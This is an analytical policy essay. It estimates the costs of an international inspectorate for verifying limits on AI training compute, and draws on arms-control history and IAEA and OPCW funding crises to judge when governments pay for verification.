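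Ten inspectors per site would keep only two on duty at a time, because it takes four or five employees to keep one person on duty around the clock. With only two inspectors per site, nobody would be there most of the time. The estimated cost per inspector may also be too low. The permanent American presence at Votkinsk cost $330,000 to $400,000 a year for each of its 30 places in 1990 dollars, or more than twice that in today's dollars. Each place took more than one person to fill, because the inspectors worked in three-week shifts.

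The budget leaves out the computers needed to re-run samples of declared work. Under the design in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya), each side would re-run the samples on its own machines inside the monitored data centre. If each side needed one rack per site, at IFP's price of $3 million per rack, this would add $75 million a year to the low case and $300 million to the high case.

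The revised budget comes to between $2.6 million and $10.4 million per site each year. The IAEA spends about €130,000 per site, because most nuclear facilities only need occasional visits. Monitoring Votkinsk cost $25 million to $30 million a year in today's money. An AI inspectorate's cost per site would fall between the two, which is plausible for a system that combines permanent monitoring with considerable automation.

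### Compared with spending on AI

Curl noted in 2024 that large technology companies planned to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on new AI data centres. If current spending is $500 billion a year (an assumed round number), the revised budget would be 0.03% to 0.4% of that. At $200 billion a year, the high case would be about 1%. The high case, which covers 200 sites, would cost less than a quarter of what xAI paid for Colossus 1.

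Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept verification equipment only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Edge taps easily meet the stricter limit. The full set of equipment might not, but it would stay well below 10%. The inspectorate's budget is therefore unlikely to prevent an agreement, though data centre owners could face much larger costs.

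### Costs outside the budget

**Lost computing performance.** In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) used two servers with two chips each to test whether limiting data exchange between chips could block large training runs. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the servers, while generating text, images and video for users sent less than 1 megabyte a second. A training method designed to communicate less cut the total data exchanged from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but this was not enough to get around the limit.

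The limit is simple to install, but it gets in the way of legitimate work. At 1 megabyte a second, a model with 671 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take almost eight days to load onto the chips, so operators would need an exemption, which a cheat could try to exploit. MIRI also points out that, when answering users, operators usually get more out of their hardware by passing data between groups of chips at high speed.

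Cankaya's design includes an optional check in which the inspectorate fills a machine's memory with random data to make sure that nothing hidden remains there. This takes tens of minutes for working memory and hours for built-in drives. A 30-minute wipe every day would take a machine out of use 2% of the time.

If verification reduced the useful output of a $1 billion data centre by 5%, and the hardware lasted four years, the owner would lose $12.5 million a year. That is twice the yearly cost of the most expensive equipment in the revised budget. Across 200 sites, the loss would be $2.5 billion a year, more than the entire inspectorate would cost.

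**Delay** is expensive because AI hardware earns nothing until it is running. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a 100-megawatt American data centre a year late would cost more than $500 million over its lifetime, or over 5% of its total value. Spread evenly over the year, that is about $1.4 million a day. An inspection delay of a little over two days would therefore cost the owner as much as ten inspectors cost in a year. A treaty could reduce this loss by setting deadlines for inspectors or letting a site open while they finish their work.

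**Exposure of secrets** is harder to price. Cankaya's taps would keep the data in the building and send the inspectorate only hashes, short digital fingerprints that identify data without revealing it. MIRI's enclosures are designed to limit leaks to a few kilobits a second, which is far cheaper than blocking them entirely. At 5 kilobits a second, the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years to leak.

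That is reassuring about model weights, but a page of text describing a new training method could be sent out in about five seconds at the same speed. MIRI chose its limit to stop a host from running hidden AI work, and a company worried about spies might want a much stricter and more expensive limit.

The problem is most acute at military and intelligence data centres. The notes to the draft treaty suggest monitoring them less invasively, which would protect their secrets but also make them the obvious place to hide a forbidden training run. How much a government would pay to avoid exposing those secrets depends on how it weighs secrecy against the danger from AI.

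**Retrofitting** can cost much more than the monitoring devices. A rack of 72 chips costs $4 million, so replacing insecure chips in even a 5,000-chip data centre could cost about $280 million if whole racks have to be replaced.

Inspectors may also need to destroy hardware, because a well-resourced state could hide a transmitter or an extra drive deep inside a server. MIRI gives a formula for the chance of finding at least one altered rack when inspectors take apart *n* racks chosen at random and a fraction *p* of all racks have been altered:

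P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The formula assumes that inspectors never miss an alteration. If one rack in ten has been altered, taking apart ten racks gives a 65% chance of finding at least one. Raising that to 95% requires taking apart 29, which would have cost about $116 million. X-rays, or destroying only the parts where alterations are easiest to hide, would be cheaper. MIRI is not sure whether even complete teardowns would give inspectors the advantage over a skilled state.

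### Why the methods available now are intrusive

Inspectors need permission to enter a site but little new technology. A device that replaces them has to satisfy two governments that distrust each other. The host must be sure the device reveals only the agreed facts, and the other government must be sure the host has not tampered with it.

According to Cankaya, researchers in nuclear arms control have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states can both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that many techniques against tampering exist, but that nobody has tested them extensively on the high-performance chips that developers use to train AI.

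Cankaya's proposal avoids the need for a device that both sides trust. Each side would check the other's equipment, and a simple optical splitter would give the host a copy of everything the taps send out. In principle, engineers could build the system from parts already on sale. The proposal is a working draft, however, and would still require people on site, because it relies on guards or cameras, control over who enters and random inspections of the hardware.

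IFP concludes that a reliable international agreement today would probably require large-scale inspections or the shutdown of data centres. Similarly, according to the notes to the draft treaty, until remote monitoring is secure, chips would have to be supervised continuously on site or switched off. A shutdown is very cheap to verify, but the owner loses a lot of money. If a year of idleness costs about as much as a year's delay, idling two 100-megawatt data centres for a year would cost more than $1 billion in total, which exceeds the original high-case budget for inspecting 200 sites.

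Waiting for better devices could also make verification more expensive. The notes to the draft treaty argue that verification will become harder and more expensive the longer AI advances, and might become impossible. At present, inspectors would mainly need to detect the training of new models. If existing models become able to do dangerous research themselves, inspectors will also have to check what people ask them to do. Limits on data exchange between chips would help little with this, because they are designed to let models keep answering.

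## When greater danger makes governments pay more, and when it does not

Governments will not necessarily pay more for verification as AI becomes more dangerous, even though a worse catastrophe would seem to justify spending more to prevent it. Inspectors' findings protect a government only if it can still act on them, and the advances that make AI more dangerous can also make violations harder to stop. Those advances can also make the contents of a data centre more valuable to keep secret.

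### A simple model

Verification can warn a government that a rival is breaking the agreement. A rough formula for what the warning is worth each year is:

value of warning = chance of cheating × gain in detection × avertable share × loss

The gain in detection is how much verification raises the probability of catching a cheat above what it would be with satellites and spies alone. The avertable share is the part of the loss that the government can still prevent after the warning.

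Suppose a rival has a 5% chance of cheating each year, and successful cheating would cost the government $1 trillion. Suppose also that verification raises the probability of detection from 30% to 70%, and that a warned government can avert a quarter of the loss. The improved detection is worth 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.25 × $1 trillion, or $5 billion a year, which is more than twice the high estimate for an AI inspectorate's budget. All four inputs are illustrative, and nobody has reliable figures for any of them.

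If the loss doubles to $2 trillion and nothing else changes, the value of the warning doubles too. But if the avertable share also falls from 0.25 to 0.1, the value drops to $4 billion. A government facing twice the loss would pay less for warning than before if the avertable share fell below 0.125.

The share could fall because training gets faster. A data centre with 20,000 chips would need about 116 days to reach the illustrative cap of 10²⁶ operations, but one with 200,000 chips would need less than 12. A government that learns of the run halfway through would have about 58 days to stop it at the smaller site and about 6 at the larger one. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on monitoring American and Chinese training runs, that catching a run after the developer has trained and copied the model is informative but too late to serve as a warning.

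A government may also have time to respond and choose not to. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that states have tended not to request challenge inspections when a great power backed the suspected violator. They propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to make the accusation.

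Verification can also deter cheating, which may be worth more than the warning it provides. Each deterred violation saves about $925 billion, slightly less than the full loss because satellites and spies would have caught some cheating anyway. If verification cut the yearly chance of cheating from 8% to 5%, deterrence would be worth about $28 billion a year, over five times the value of the warning.

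However, deterrence depends on the penalty for cheating. A rival that keeps its gains even when caught will cheat unless the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain. With a penalty of $300 billion and a gain of $150 billion, detection has to be more than 50% likely. If AI advances and the gain rises to $250 billion, detection has to be more than 83% likely. If the gain exceeds $300 billion, even certain detection would not deter the rival, and the other parties would need a harsher penalty.

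Verification can also make a treaty possible, as on-site measurement did for the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. If a treaty reduced the yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss by one percentage point, it would be worth $10 billion a year. If nobody would sign it without verification, the verification would be worth up to the full $10 billion a year. This value overlaps with the value of deterrence, so simply adding the two would count some of the benefit twice.

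A government has to weigh these benefits against the money it spends and the secrets it exposes. Of the benefits, the table includes only the value of warning, and it uses assumed figures for the harm from exposing secrets.

| $ billion a year | Starting case | Loss doubles | Loss doubles, avertable share falls to 0.1 | Same, and secrets become more valuable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of warning | 5 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
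| Cost of exposed secrets | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Left to spend on inspections | 3 | 8 | 2 | None |

The last column is plausible for AI. A training method that gives a country a small commercial advantage today could give it a military one later, and the country would then want to guard it more closely.

Warning is also less attractive to a government that expects to win the race, because a reciprocal agreement requires it to give warning as well as receive it. Daley thinks such a bargain is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a technological lead will last. If a large enough lead in AI were decisive, the country ahead would have little reason to take part in monitoring, even though the country behind would welcome it.

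### Why arms control is rare

Arms races waste resources that rivals could save by negotiating the same balance of power. The world spent $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, yet treaties that limit arms are scarce. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the main obstacle is that inspectors would learn more than whether a state is cheating. They find the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors see enough.

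In their model, one state can arm and another watches it. The watching state either takes costly action, such as an attack or an arms build-up of its own, or offers a settlement. The other state decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. It can then invest secretly in new weapons, which may or may not succeed before the watching state notices. If the watching state discovers the cheating, the deal ends. The potential cheat complies only if

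δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

- λ is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in one round
- τ is the chance that monitoring exposes a programme that has not yet succeeded
- S is the surplus the two states share by avoiding conflict or an arms race
- G is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapon than with no deal
- k is the cost of the programme
- δ, which is less than 1, discounts what happens in the next round.

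The left side is the most the cheat can expect to lose when the deal ends, and the right side is its expected gain from cheating.

Greater danger can affect either side of the formula. If a new AI system would give its owner a larger military advantage, G rises and the deal needs better monitoring. If an uncontrolled race would hurt both countries more, perhaps because either could lose control of its systems, S rises and weaker monitoring is enough. Coe and Vaynman do not discuss AI, but their formula implies that agreement is easier when the danger is shared and harder when it comes from the advantage a rival could gain. Most descriptions of advanced AI include both kinds of danger.

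Monitoring must also not reveal too much. Inspectors who visit a base to look for banned missiles may learn how to attack it. If the inspecting state would gain more from exploiting this information than from keeping the deal, the other state will expect it to do so and refuse access. A deal is therefore possible only if some level of monitoring is thorough enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that it invites attack.

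This makes secrets matter more than in the simple model, where a large enough benefit can always outweigh them. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the trade-off between transparency and security can prevent an agreement that would leave both states much better off. They also show that if monitoring revealed only compliance, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting cheating was. Their appendix extends the main results to the case where both states can arm.

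Coe and Vaynman leave the inspectorate's budget out of their model because they consider it "typically negligible" beside the costs of arming and conflict. They accept that a high enough budget could in theory prevent a deal. Estimates for an AI inspectorate suggest that its budget would be roughly as small compared with those costs.

In some historical negotiations, both sides recognised the danger and still refused inspections. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how few military supplies it had. The great powers did agree to limit large warships, which spies could easily see under construction. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it continued to obstruct inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and his personal security office. American intelligence had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States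 was trying to overthrow Saddam.

The INF Treaty shows how inspections can become less of a threat to a country's secrets. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspecting any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that the United States could not accept such inspections either. Later talks produced the narrower inspection arrangement at Votkinsk. Soviet leaders had also come to believe that their generals were resisting inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military power.

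In these cases, officials worried about exposure in private as well as in public, which is good evidence that the trade-off is real but weaker evidence of how often it is decisive. Coe and Vaynman chose three settings, which together account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but they did not test every failed negotiation. In the INF case, the general improvement in relations under Gorbachev could have both made inspections seem less threatening and made an agreement more desirable.

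### Telling weapons from civilian technology

The trade-off is harsher for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains the variation with two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and inspectors need to look more closely when it is low. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. A close look reveals more secrets unrelated to the agreement when integration is high.

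Vaynman and Volpe assessed 24 military technologies. Some changed category over time, giving 29 cases in all.

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles after 1970: limits agreed, at first without inspections | Warships and aircraft: limits agreed, checked by intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear and chemical technology: limits agreed, often with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and spacecraft since 1970: almost no limits agreed |

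They call the bottom right-hand group the "dead zone", and their main example is anti-satellite weapons. The superpowers knew that an arms race in space could make war more likely, but talks on banning these weapons failed in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. A spacecraft able to dock with a satellite could repair or sabotage it. The Soviet Union wanted a ban to include the US Space Shuttle, which the Americans regarded as civilian. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify, and that inspections could pose an unacceptable risk by disclosing information.

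Around the time of the last round, the same two governments accepted inspectors at their missile bases under the INF Treaty of 1987, so neither general hostility nor a blanket refusal of inspections can explain their failure to agree on satellites.

Civilian and military nuclear material are also hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or bombs. But the nuclear industry is fairly isolated, so inspectors learn little there about a country's other forces. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage. They also recognised that inspections would show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb, and so give it less reason to attack. The simple model leaves out the benefit an innocent state may gain from being inspected.

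Only two cases fall in the easiest group and five in the dead zone, and Vaynman and Volpe did the classification themselves. Their theory also holds other political factors constant, but those factors varied across the historical cases. The comparison is persuasive for particular technologies such as satellites, but it does not give a reliable success rate for each group.

### Does AI belong in the dead zone?

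Vaynman and Volpe expect that inspectors won't be able to tell military AI from civilian AI without studying its inner workings. They also expect both armies and companies to use AI almost everywhere. For both reasons, they predict "insurmountable challenges" for efforts to control it. This is an extrapolation, because their study covers weapons and the vehicles that carry them, while AI is a technology that improves many other systems.

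Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments regulate what states do with AI instead of what they possess. The effects of an action are easier to observe, but they acknowledge that the response can come only after the damage. In the simple model, detection would improve and the avertable share would fall. This approach could work for an AI-assisted cyberattack that causes limited damage, but it would be of little use against an irreversible catastrophe.

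One reply is that a cap on training does not require inspectors to separate military from civilian AI. If every run above 10²⁶ operations is forbidden, inspectors only need to know how large a run is. Coe and Vaynman mention that states between the world wars could similarly have banned all motor vehicles to avoid having to distinguish military from civilian ones. Like a broad AI cap, such a ban would have been costly to the civilian economy.

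Daley places advanced AI computing between missile silos and biotechnology in how easy it is to monitor, because a cluster of thousands of chips is a visible industrial installation that needs a lot of power and cooling. But the same cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A monitor measuring its activity could learn how quickly a country can mobilise computing power and which sites do national security work.

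Governments could reduce that exposure by deciding early where to build. Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI data centres separate from other data centres and from sensitive military sites. This would reduce integration before any inspector arrived. It would not help with clusters that companies and intelligence agencies already share, and the armed forces may not want their AI systems in buildings that foreigners can visit.

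Privacy-preserving methods address the trade-off more directly. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme in which a data centre that both sides have checked would carry out agreed calculations on confidential records and release only the answer, for example that no run exceeded the cap. If it worked as intended, inspectors could be much more thorough without learning much more confidential information. Their five-year estimate for data centre rules already takes secret work and capable adversaries into account. Baker and colleagues consider confidential verification especially feasible for large-scale AI, but warn that the methods are at an early stage.

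Daley is more cautious, because a long series of reports may show how often a laboratory runs experiments or when its chips fail, even if cryptographic proofs limit what each report reveals. A rival could combine the reports with satellite images, electricity use and job advertisements, or store them until it has better AI to analyse them. According to Daley, researchers have shown how to measure and reduce such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but not across a whole system facing a hostile state.

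Better analysis could make an agreement harder to reach. If a host expects a rival to infer more from each report, it will release less data. The rival will then be less certain that the host is complying and demand more access, which increases the host's fear of spying. Daley recommends two steps that would slow this cycle but not end it: letting the host check exactly what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed, and having independent experts test proposed systems for leaks.

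Even when verification technology improves, governments must also decide how much doubt they will accept. In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive nuclear test ban and the United States asked for seven, but neither number came from seismology. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the tests that required inspections. Each side's willingness to fund verification depended partly on a political judgement about how certain it needed to be.

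The replies cast doubt on the prediction of insurmountable obstacles, at least for a cap on large training runs. Inspectors can measure a run's size without judging its purpose, and much of the training happens in a limited number of large buildings. The case for pessimism is stronger for AI in weapons, where even Harack and colleagues expect severe political difficulties.

### Do more dangerous weapons get stricter verification?

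If danger reliably increased willingness to pay, treaties on the most dangerous weapons should have the strictest verification. Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, tested this in April 2026 with 31 agreements from Uppsala University's arms control database. They gave each agreement a verification intensity score from 0 to 100, based on six features:

- the number of verification mechanisms
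- how deep inspectors' access goes
- whether inspections happen automatically or a party can delay or refuse them
- how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties
- whether the treaty has provisions on national technical means.

The number of mechanisms and the depth of access each have a weight of 2.0. Automatic inspections and the coverage of phases each have a weight of 1.5. The other two features have lower weights because the team regards them as institutional arrangements that do not directly verify anything.

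On average, treaties on high-risk weapons scored 13.97 points higher than treaties on low-risk weapons. This supports the idea that governments accept stricter verification when the danger is greater. But scores vary widely among treaties on high-risk weapons.

| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| 2015 Iran nuclear deal | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36.47 |
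| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

START I and the Biological Weapons Convention both cover weapons that could kill enormous numbers of people, but their scores differ by almost 40 points, nearly three times the average gap between high-risk and low-risk treaties. The Biological Weapons Convention has never had a verification protocol. The Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory, scored above the average for high-risk treaties although it limited no weapons.

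The Antarctic and Seabed treaties have low scores for a different reason. They were mainly meant to keep weapons out of places that had few or none. In the simple model, a low chance of cheating reduces the value of verification even if a violation would be serious.

The team attributes the high scores to political symmetry, meaning that the United States and the Soviet Union had equal reason to demand thorough checks and equal power to insist on them. This explanation fits START and the INF Treaty, but not the Iran deal, which has the fourth-highest score although only Iran's nuclear programme was under inspection. The trade-off over secrets fits the Iran deal better. Coe and Vaynman observe that the deal allowed comprehensive monitoring of civilian nuclear plants but not of the military bases where inspections might have revealed targets for an attack.

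Trust and timing may matter too. Using a larger set of 128 agreements, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. They conclude that verification requires mutual trust at a time of high mutual vulnerability. But the decline alone cannot show whether trust or some other change was responsible. According to an article in War on the Rocks, arms control has been possible both in tense periods and in better ones. Trust also plays a smaller role in Coe and Vaynman's model, because rivals who can monitor each other well enough need it less.

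The 13.97-point gap warrants caution. The team chose the weights itself, although an interactive tool lets users change them. Giving so much weight to the number of mechanisms favours treaties that divide verification into many separate procedures, as the American-Soviet agreements often did. With only 31 agreements, a few unusual treaties can also move the averages considerably.

A bigger problem is that the sample appears to cover only treaties with at least one verification mechanism, since Chennery and colleagues found such mechanisms in exactly 31 agreements in the same database. Nearly 40% of the 128 agreements in the larger set have no oversight. Leaving them out could make the gap look larger or smaller, depending on how many of them concern dangerous weapons.

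Treaties that nobody signed are missing as well, including the proposed bans on anti-satellite weapons. Suppose governments attempt ten treaties on very dangerous weapons. Four are signed, with an average score of 50, and six collapse because neither side will admit inspectors. If the failures count as zero, the average for all ten is only 20. A sample of signed treaties can therefore show strict verification for dangerous weapons even when danger usually prevents agreement.

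The score also describes what a treaty allows, not what governments spend. The INF Treaty has a single score, although the United States spent far more than the Soviet Union to exercise much the same inspection rights.

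## How crises have moved money and priority

A danger can grow for years without affecting budgets until one event changes priorities within months. Political scientists call a sudden, visible harm or discovery that moves an issue up the political agenda a focusing event. Such events have brought new money to nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors, usually first as voluntary contributions, which governments give outside an organisation's regular budget and often reserve for a particular purpose. Assessed contributions, the compulsory shares that fund the regular budget, have responded much more slowly.

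### From attention to money

The best-known theory of how events change policy comes from John Kingdon, an American political scientist who interviewed people working on health and transport policy. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) describes Kingdon's three "streams" of problems, policy ideas and politics, which mostly run independently. People who promote a particular solution, called policy entrepreneurs, wait for a window of opportunity to attach it to a problem while the political mood is favourable. A worsening statistic or a focusing event can open that window.

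Kingdon used the term "focusing event" broadly enough to include symbols that catch on and politicians' personal experiences. Birkland defines a potential focusing event more narrowly, as one that is rare and harmful, affects a specific community, and becomes known to leaders and the public at the same time. He calls it "potential" because nobody can tell until afterwards how much attention an event will attract. He looks for its effects over the next two years, although some fade much sooner.

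Once an event has opened a policy window, advocates present it as a policy failure that their proposal would have prevented. Opponents try to slow the process until alarm fades and discussion turns to costs. Birkland's earlier study of natural disasters and industrial accidents, *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), found that interest groups often try to expand or contain an issue in this way. The same event can also support different conclusions. Several countries reopened debates about nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident, and they did not all reach the same answer. Birkland stresses that an event can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but does not guarantee any change.

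Some policies hardly change despite many events. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) points to "policy monopolies", a concept from Baumgartner and Jones (1993) in which a stable group controls both how people define an issue and who has access to the institutions that decide it. Something similar existed at the IAEA, where the largest donors let the regular budget grow only to cover inflation and pay increases, and developing countries insisted that spending on safeguards stay in balance with technical aid.

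These theories deal mainly with attention and policy, and Kingdon's comes from American domestic politics. An international inspectorate also needs a government willing to pay for it, so a ready-made proposal and a sponsor with money must both be in place before attention fades.

### Iraq: new powers in the 1990s, a larger budget in 2003

GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998) cites a State Department official who said that governments had been reluctant to accept more intrusive inspections before 1991, but that the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme made the need for them clear.

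The agency's powers grew in steps. In 1992 and 1993 its 35-state Board of Governors reaffirmed the agency's right to inspect undeclared sites and required states to provide information about new plants earlier. In 1995 the Board approved more unannounced inspections and environmental sampling, in which inspectors look for traces of nuclear material on surfaces or in air, soil and water. The Additional Protocol followed in 1997. It is a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors access to more places, including suspect ones.

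Members expected savings from new technology and fewer routine visits to cover the cost of these measures in the long run, a principle called cost neutrality. GAO doubted that they would. The IAEA had estimated that remote monitoring at 79 facilities could save $2.3 million a year in inspection effort, but the equipment would cost about $6.25 million to install and $1 million a year to operate. If the estimated saving did not already subtract operating costs, it would take almost five years to recover the installation cost.

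GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2005) reported that the savings had still not appeared. The IAEA had reduced inspections in some countries, but it needed more staff at headquarters to analyse the incoming data. Each day of complementary access also required four days of preparation and analysis, compared with two for a routine inspection.

Voluntary contributions made up part of the difference. The table gives GAO's figures for selected years.

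| Year | Regular safeguards budget ($ million) | Voluntary contributions ($ million) | US share of voluntary contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 57.1 | 4.3 | 60% |
| 1995 | 72.2 | 14.0 | 84% |
| 1996 | 74.7 | 8.5 | 57% |
| 1997 | 78.3 | 19.5 | 87% |
| 1998 | 80.5 | 10.2 | 76% |
| 2001 | 70.1 | 18.7 | 89% |
| 2004 | 115.2 | 17.4 | 71% |

These figures are in current dollars, and exchange rates explain much of the change in the regular budget after 1998. Voluntary contributions grew partly because of Iraq, but also because the amount of nuclear material under safeguards was rising and the United States wanted the agency to check surplus material from its own weapons programme.

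The IAEA's regular safeguards budget grew somewhat before 2003. GAO calculated in 1998 that it had grown by an average of 2.28% a year above inflation since 1989, or about 20% over eight years, although this included pay rises. Even so, the IAEA estimated that it needed $28 million more to carry out its safeguards duties in full, according to GAO, but its members continued to allow no real growth. The IAEA proposed another budget without real growth for 2003, but warned of a "pressing need" for more money in the following two years.

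In July 2003 the IAEA's Board of Governors agreed to add $15 million to a regular budget of $245 million, with the increase due to reach $25 million by 2007. Most of it went to verification, which the agency's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, called the most chronically underfunded programme. The IAEA's *Report to the Board of Governors by the Co-Chairmen* (2003) gives the planned rise in verification spending, from $89.3 million in 2003 to $100.4 million in 2004 and $108.7 million in 2007, an increase of 21.7% before inflation. The agency's staff had asked for $108.5 million in 2004, a level that verification spending was not due to reach until 2007.

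The increase was part of a larger bargain in which future targets for the technical aid fund would take account of changes in the regular budget, and countries behind on their dues could take ten years instead of five to catch up. One member state still had reservations. GAO reports that the United States led the campaign for more money, and that a State Department analysis had put the need at about $30 million. Safeguards received less, $19.4 million spread over four years.

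The budget agreement came twelve years after the discovery in Iraq. By then, North Korea had stopped the agency's verification work in the country, in December 2002, and ElBaradei was pressing Iran to clear up questions about its own programme. According to State Department officials, the United States sought the increase because the post-1991 measures had created more work than the budget could cover. This links the money to Iraq but does not explain why members agreed in 2003 rather than in 1998. The crises in North Korea and Iran may have influenced them, or the shortfall may have become too large to ignore.

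The agency's special mandate to verify disarmament in Iraq received nothing from the regular budget. The 2003 budget tables list it under "Extrabudgetary Funding Only".

### September 2001: a voluntary fund within months

The attacks of 11 September 2001 made governments fear that terrorists would steal nuclear material or attack a nuclear power station, though the attacks themselves had involved neither. The IAEA responded with nuclear security work, which mostly means helping countries guard their own material. This work is separate from verification, but the IAEA and many of the same donors pay for both.

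The proposals were largely ready. The IAEA had run a nuclear security programme since 1995, and in May 2001 a group of experts had recommended strengthening the international convention on protecting nuclear material. In November the Board told ElBaradei to proceed urgently where money was available. That month the United States and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private organisation, each pledged $1.2 million. By March 2002, when the Board approved an action plan in principle, the agency had calculated it needed $12 million a year for its programmes and another $20 million a year for urgent security upgrades.

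The Board financed the plan through a new voluntary Nuclear Security Fund because, according to IAEA's *Nuclear Security* (2002), some of the measures were urgent and members disagreed about how to pay for them. A voluntary fund let willing governments start without waiting for the others.

The money came in more slowly than the pledges. Six months after the Board approved the plan, the IAEA had received $3.4 million, a little over half of what six months of the basic programme would cost. By the end of July 2003, it had received $13.3 million of the $22.9 million pledged (IAEA, 2003). The United States accounted for two-thirds of the amount pledged.

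By mid-May 2005, contributions had reached $36.7 million, according to GAO. At $12 million a year, the basic programme would have cost about $38 million over those 38 months, so donors eventually came close to covering it, but the fund never had enough for the additional $20 million a year. In 2003, donors earmarked more than 94% of the money for specific activities, so the agency could not freely move it to whatever it considered most urgent.

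The fund began as a temporary solution that the IAEA planned to review after one or two years. In 2005, however, the Board continued voluntary funding "without targets" for 2006–2009, according to the IAEA. A later budget agreement moved some security spending into the regular budget. World Nuclear News' *Bumpy road to budget deal* reports that Western countries had pushed for the change when 95% of the money was voluntary. Developing countries were disappointed because they would have preferred more technical aid.

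Political attention revived with the Nuclear Security Summits, which Barack Obama began in 2010. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reports that summit pledges consistently increased the funding of the IAEA's nuclear security office. The last summit took place in 2016. NTI (2025), which had made one of the first two pledges in 2001, found that leaders' attention to nuclear security was declining by almost every measure.

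Some donors kept contributing. The EU has given nearly €67 million to the agency's nuclear security work since 2003, or roughly €3 million a year (EU, 2026).

### Syria and Iran

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Within six weeks, Syria had agreed to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, both the OPCW and the UN Security Council had required it to give up its chemical weapons, and inspectors had arrived. The convention normally makes a state pay for destroying its own weapons, but Syria said it could not afford to.

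Other governments paid through trust funds at the OPCW and the UN. The OPCW's fund for destroying the weapons received about €50 million. Governments also contributed in kind. Danish and Norwegian ships carried the chemicals out of Syria, and the United States neutralised the most dangerous ones aboard one of its own ships. The last declared chemicals left Syria in June 2014, ten months after the attack.

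The work moved quickly in large part because donors knew what they were funding and when it would end, and because the OPCW already had trained inspectors and a treaty that set out their duties. Checking whether Syria had declared everything was much harder. It took inspectors many more years, and the OPCW had to keep asking for voluntary contributions.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a useful example of how governments pay for new verification, although it came out of long negotiations rather than a focusing event. The IAEA estimated that the extra monitoring would cost about €9 million a year. Voluntary contributions were to cover all of it in 2016, the first year, but the regular budget took over roughly half from 2017.

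Carlson and Tilemann (2026), in *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, argue that the demands of inspections in Iraq and Iran, combined with limits on the regular budget, made the International Atomic Energy Agency more dependent on voluntary contributions. They warn that this can give donors disproportionate influence over an organisation that is supposed to be neutral.

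A well-funded inspectorate is of little use without access, and the special monitoring in Iran did not end for lack of money. The United States left the nuclear deal in 2018, and Iran stopped applying the additional measures in 2021. Inspectors had to leave the country after its nuclear facilities were bombed in June 2025. The IAEA (2026) reported that it had stopped all fieldwork in Iran in February 2026, although Carlson and Tilemann wrote in September that inspections were continuing at the Bushehr power plant.

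### Does the pattern hold?

| Case | New powers or mandate | First additional money | Support from the regular budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's programme, found in 1991 | 1992–97 | Voluntary contributions, rising from 1992 | Significant increase agreed after 12 years |
| Attacks of September 2001 | Stronger convention agreed in 2005, in force in 2016 | Voluntary pledges after two months | Partial, several years later |
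| Syrian chemical attack, 2013 | Within six weeks | Trust funds within months | Donors financed the removal, which took ten months |
| Iran deal, 2015 | In the deal itself | Voluntary contributions in the first year | About half from the second year |

Voluntary money came first in all four cases, probably because a larger regular budget needs broad agreement among members that want different things from the organisation, while a voluntary contribution needs only one willing government. In Iraq's case, though, voluntary contributions to safeguards already existed before the crisis, and the crisis only increased them.

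The four cases also have a selection problem, because money eventually arrived in each of them. Crises that produced neither a fund nor an inspection are hard to find in budget documents, so these cases cannot show how often a crisis leads to spending.

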